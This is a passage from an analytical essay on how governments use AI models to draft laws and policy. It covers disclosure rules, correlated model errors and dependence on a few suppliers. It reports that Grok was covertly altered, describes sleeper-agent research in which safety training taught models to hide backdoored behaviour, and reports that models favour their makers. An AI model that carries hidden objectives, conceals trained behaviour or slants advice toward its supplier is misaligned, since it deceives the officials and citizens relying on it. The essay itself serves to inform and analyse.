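Freedom of information laws have produced some of the best evidence about how governments use these tools, including DOGE's slides and the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, the former British technology secretary. But these laws have large gaps. The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover Congress, and it lets agencies withhold many drafts and much of their internal advice. British law has an exemption for policy that is still being developed, which officials must weigh against the public interest. If an official types a question into a personal account, the government may never have a copy to release.

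According to McMahon, the government told the Supreme Court that the US Act doesn't cover DOGE because DOGE only advises the president and so isn't an "agency". In a separate case about access to other departments' records, the government argued that DOGE was an agency under a different law. The judge in that case described DOGE as an agency "when it is convenient".

Rules written specifically for AI are mostly weaker than these general laws. The British government's AI Playbook, published in 2025, tells officials to keep meaningful human control at the right stages, but it is guidance for departments that the public cannot enforce. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organisation of parliaments, issued voluntary guidelines in 2024. The US House has its own guidance, but few of its staff seem to know about it.

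The EU's AI Act is binding, but it barely covers drafting legislation or advising on policy. Its list of high-risk uses includes tools that help judges and tools meant to influence elections, but not tools for drafting laws. Under the Act, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Almost every ministry would claim to meet both conditions, and readers couldn't tell how long the review took.

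| Rule | Who could detect a breach | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| US duty to give adequate reasons | People the regulation harms, mostly from the published text and the record | A court can strike the regulation down or send it back |
| Freedom of information laws | Anyone who asks, if the record exists and no exemption applies | An order to release the record |
| White House guidance on neutral AI | The agency, if it asks the supplier for enough detail | The agency can end the contract |
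| British AI Playbook | Managers in the department | Whatever the department decides |
| US House guidance | Colleagues, or the public after a careless paste | No known punishments |
| EU duty to label published text | National regulators, probably after a tip from inside | Possible fines, though each country decides whether its public bodies pay them |

Outsiders can rarely detect a breach of these rules unless someone has kept the prompt. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher recommends that agency lawyers and policymakers who review a model's output also see the prompts that produced it, to help them notice leading questions. He presents this as good management and doesn't suggest that a court would enforce it.

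An agency could explain that a model sorted the comments and officials wrote the replies. This would be far more useful than a general notice that "AI assisted with this document," which will soon mean very little because it will be true of nearly everything. The agency could go further and publish the prompts with the final rule.

However, officials who expect their prompts to appear in a newspaper may not ask a model for the strongest case against the minister's plan, which is one of the best uses of these tools. A reasonable compromise would be to keep every prompt but, once the decision is final, publish only those used to produce evidence, sort comments or supply text for the rule.

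### California's proposed ban

Maggy Krell's proposed amendment to the state constitution carries the harshest penalty of any of these rules. It would invalidate any law in which AI had replaced human decision-making. NPR reports that Krell planned to introduce it on 7 December 2026. It would be added to Article IV, which sets out the legislature's powers, and would need approval from two-thirds of each chamber and then from voters. Krell chose an amendment over an ordinary bill partly because she wants voters to discuss what AI should do.

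Some public feeling supports her aim. Law professor Cary Coglianese thinks Americans might object, as Koreans did when their president cited Gemini, that they had elected "a president, not an algorithm". He also says many people feel an "ick factor" about laws created by something non-human. But he hopes AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice, and a broad ban might prevent that.

Ryan Calo's objection that such a ban must specify what it forbids and to whom it applies is hard to answer. A legislator who asks a model which of five states has the best tenancy law, and copies the one it recommends, has used it for research, which Krell would allow, but has also let it choose the policy. It is just as hard to say to whom the ban should apply. If a lobbyist has a model write a bill and a legislator introduces it unread, it isn't obvious whether the AI or the lobbyist replaced the legislator's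 judgment. Legislators already adopt lobbyists' drafts whole, and nobody proposes to invalidate those laws.

If courts had to decide whether a breach had occurred, people who had lost under the law would have the strongest reason to look for one. A landlord facing a fine could demand the prompts of every legislator who had worked on a tenancy act. If a judge then struck the act down, tenants would lose their protection because of something a legislator did in private, while the legislator might face no penalty. Legislators would also have good reason to delete their prompts or use a chatbot at home.

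A narrower rule could avoid much of this by regulating something people can observe. For example, a chamber could require a bill's sponsor to file a short statement of who or what drafted each part and which policy choices the sponsor made. The chamber's ethics committee would handle false statements, and the law would stay in force. Some members would sign without thinking, as they may already do with bills. But a sponsor who said they chose the definition of "small business" would at least have to be ready to explain it in committee.

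## Many governments relying on a few AI companies

Rules on disclosure and responsibility mostly deal with one office at a time, but many offices now use the same few models. SweetREX and the US Transportation Department's drafting plan used Google's Gemini. Britain's Consult and Deloitte's Australian review used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Microsoft's Copilot, which the US House bought and twelve British public bodies tested, has run mostly on OpenAI's models. Nobody seems to have counted how much government work goes to each supplier.

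### One mistake in thirty laws

Suppose 30 US states each want a law requiring landlords to test private wells, and every drafter has a 5% chance of leaving arsenic off the list of substances to test for. If 30 people draft independently, one or two states will typically miss arsenic, and anyone who compares the bills will see the gap. If all 30 states use one model that makes the same choice every time, there is a 95% chance that no state makes the mistake and a 5% chance that they all do. The average is 1.5 faulty laws either way, but in the second case comparing the bills would not expose the mistake, because every bill would contain it.

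Real models are less uniform than this, because their answers vary and each state would write its own prompt. A company can also correct a known fault once for everyone, though states would still have to amend any affected laws they had passed. Legislatures repeated each other's mistakes long before ChatGPT, by copying bills from interest groups. But software can trace a copied bill by its wording, while 30 bills from one model could have the same omission even if they were worded differently. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) notes that most models lean in a similar political direction, so that leaning could spread in the same way.

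### How often models make the same mistakes

Governments that use different models may still get the same wrong advice, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two large sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models and the other from 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they should make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes may be shared.

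Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. By the same formula, panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so people share errors too, but less. The test counted the answer that most of 100 people had chosen as correct, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes.

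| Result | Observed | If choices were random or errors independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two wrong models give the same wrong answer, 71-model set (Kim and colleagues) | 60% | 33% |
| The same, 349-model set (Kim and colleagues) | 42% | 13% |
| Unanimous answers from nine models that are wrong (Kohli) | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| Job applicants whom 20 simulated employers all reject (Kim and colleagues) | about 20% | 0.3% |

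In the last row, each employer used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. Some applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so careful human recruiters would also have rejected more than 0.3% of all applicants.

Using more models doesn't help with a question that all of them get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 suppliers and found that every one failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). It was very rare for every model to fail the same multiple-choice science question. But when the models had to write their own answers to those questions, which is more like drafting a law, they all failed the same 12.7%.

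These tests have answer keys, which policy questions usually lack. The closest test to government work is *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, in which four models divided a national social budget. On average, they gave pensions 15.3% of Spain's budget, while European countries typically spend 40% to 45%. Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek had almost the same spending pattern, with a correlation of 0.99. But GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9%, while Claude gave them 25.6%.

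A budget that differs from current spending isn't necessarily wrong. The form the models filled in may also explain part of the result. It had 72 lines, five for pensions and seven for housing. Splitting the money evenly between the lines would give pensions 7% and housing 10%, close to GPT-4o's figure for pensions and the models' average of 8.7% for housing. If a government sent one badly designed form to every department, the form could cause the same error whichever model the departments used.

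Researchers disagree about how similar models' more creative answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). The river appeared in 80.5% of answers, but many rarer comparisons also appeared, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Neither study collected human answers, and people might also mostly choose a river. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so an official who wants unusual policy options should probably ask for them explicitly.

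### What a supplier wants from the law

AI companies have a stake in laws on copyright, energy, government purchasing and AI itself. Suppose a legislator asks a chatbot for a bill on accidents caused by AI, and the draft makes the business using the model liable instead of the company that built it. That clause could save AI companies a lot of money. If a lobbyist had suggested it, the legislator would at least know who employed the lobbyist. With a chatbot, the legislator would have no easy way to tell whether the clause reflects the AI company's interests or older product laws in the training data.

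There is some evidence that models favour their makers in conversation. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how models respond to news stories about their own company and about other companies. On its scale, 0 means equal treatment and 1 means that a model is entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to others. xAI's models scored 0.15, a small but measurable bias.

A model may slant a law towards its supplier without the company having planned it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models preferred whichever company they had been told they came from, and that giving them a false identity reversed the preference. A government could test for this by asking a model to draft the same AI bill under different identities. No one appears to have published such a test, so a law slanted towards the supplier remains a plausible but undocumented harm.

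A company whose model advises governments on AI policy has a conflict of interest even if the model's drafts are unbiased. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared AI safety standards. Officials can easily allow for OpenAI's interest when they read the paper, but they may forget to do so if they ask ChatGPT to assess the proposal.

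### Models altered to favour someone

A deliberate, secret change to a model could come from a company's management, an employee acting alone, or a state that has pressured the company or broken into its systems. In the well example, an altered model might define an "approved test" so that only one manufacturer's kit qualifies, in a clause that would look like an ordinary technical detail.

People have already altered a widely used chatbot without announcing it. In February 2025, users found that xAI's Grok had standing instructions to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk, the company's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had not sought approval. In May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change. Users spotted both changes quickly, but a bias that appeared only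 in bills on well testing would attract much less attention.

Changes made through training are harder to find because there is no instruction to read. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe computer code under one condition and flawed code under another. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and some of it taught the models to hide it better. Anthropic later found that fairly simple measurements of a model's internal activity could reveal when such behaviour was about to appear. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and a skilled attacker's change might look different.

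In a 2025 exercise, also run by Anthropic, four teams examined a model with a hidden objective. Three found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. A government that only rents a commercial model usually lacks that access too.

Ordinary testing may also miss a rare trigger. If an altered model misbehaves on one request in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of including at least one such request. No government is publicly known to have based a law on the output of a model secretly altered in this way. Bribed advisers are a much older problem, but a single adviser rarely works for as many as 30 states, as a widely used model could.

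### Officials who can't do without the model

Governments could also lose control without anyone intending it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even incremental improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. Their argument about the state runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments serve their citizens partly because of elections, and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army.
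2. AI gradually takes over this work because it is cheaper or better, and a government that refuses to use it risks falling behind its rivals.
3. The state then depends less on its citizens, who lose the power that came from being able to withhold their work or refuse orders.
4. Administration becomes too fast and complicated for people to follow without AI. Elections continue, but they give voters less control over what the government does.
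5. Similar changes in the economy and culture reinforce this one, which makes it hard to reverse.

Drafting and advice matter mainly at the second and fourth steps. If a health department let a model maintain its well-testing rules for ten years, it could still switch the model off, but its staff might all be unable to explain why the arsenic limit was set at that level. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar future in July 2025, in which people can't understand AI systems "but we do kind of have to rely on them".

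The uses governments have disclosed show little sign yet that whole institutions can't function without a language model, so that level of dependence remains a prediction. Congressional aides who draft with Copilot could go back to drafting without it, and the time savings in official trials were mostly modest. Individual drafters may lose some skill, however.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption looks stronger now than it did in 2025. The assumption that people would let their institutions drift for decades without reacting may be weaker. South Korean politicians objected within days when their president cited Gemini, and Maggy Krell wants Californians to vote on the subject before any such dependence has developed.

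Elections may also protect people better than the third step implies. Pensioners mostly don't work or serve in armies, yet governments work hard to win their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers and soldiers who would defend their right to vote, and that nobody has seen a democracy in which hardly anyone's work is needed. A different reply, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, suggests the decline may have begun long before AI. If so, AI is a smaller cause of the decline but could still speed it up.

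### The November 2026 dispute

AI company leaders argued publicly about a more extreme version of this question in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

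Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already urged a Harvard audience to reject what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share "the intuition that it is inevitable", not that they think it is good.

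Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it.

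*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month, so the two men's stated positions on who should govern are close. Amodei treats completing tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, as separate from governing, and has mixed views on how far to automate them. Drafting a law can involve both. Writing 20 pages of statute is a task much like writing software, but deciding whether landlords must test for arsenic is governing, and a model can do both in response to a single prompt.

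### What the remedies can fix

Using several AI suppliers protects a government well against losing one. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from government contracts on 27 February 2026 because the company would not allow its products to be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An agency that relied on Anthropic's Claude for all its drafting would have had a serious problem. Using a second supplier also makes one company's bias easier to notice.

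It helps much less with shared errors. If two models each accept a fraction *p* of false statements, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the fraction that both accept is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two models each wrongly accept 10% of cases, both will wrongly accept the same case 1% of the time when their errors are independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.36 between models from the same developer and 0.26 between models from different developers. At those correlations, both models would wrongly accept 4.2% and 3.3% of cases, respectively. The paper's tests read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one way of reading that activity, choosing models from different developers reduced the share of cases both wrongly accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, it increased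 the share from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect shared errors without an answer key. An official could ask two models whether a bill covers wells that serve a single house, and separately whether it exempts them. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. On written answers, this kind of check caught 30% to 78% of the false statements that both models accepted. It misses a shared error if each model's two answers are consistent with each other.

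Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let a government keep an exact version for years without the supplier withdrawing it or quietly changing it. Specialists can also examine the model's internals, though having the files doesn't by itself reveal hidden behaviour. But openness doesn't prevent shared errors, since all 15 models in Gorbett and colleagues' tests were open-weight. A publicly run model would remove the company's commercial interest but give the government of the day a similar opportunity to slant the advice, so opposition legislators would be safer with their own copy.

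Independent audits are most useful for finding supplier bias and covert changes, if auditors get the kind of access the three successful teams had. Auditors could request the same bill many times, changing only the companies' names. They would need to repeat the audit whenever the supplier updated the model, and even a good audit could miss behavior that only a rare trigger sets off.

Of these remedies, only keeping enough skilled people deals directly with dependence. A department could draft one rule in ten without a model, or switch its models off for a week each year to see what work stops. This costs money and gives up some of the time that models save, but governments can share the expense. If just one of the 30 states paid a water chemist to write its list of substances without a model, the other 29 would notice the missing arsenic as soon as they compared their bills with that one.
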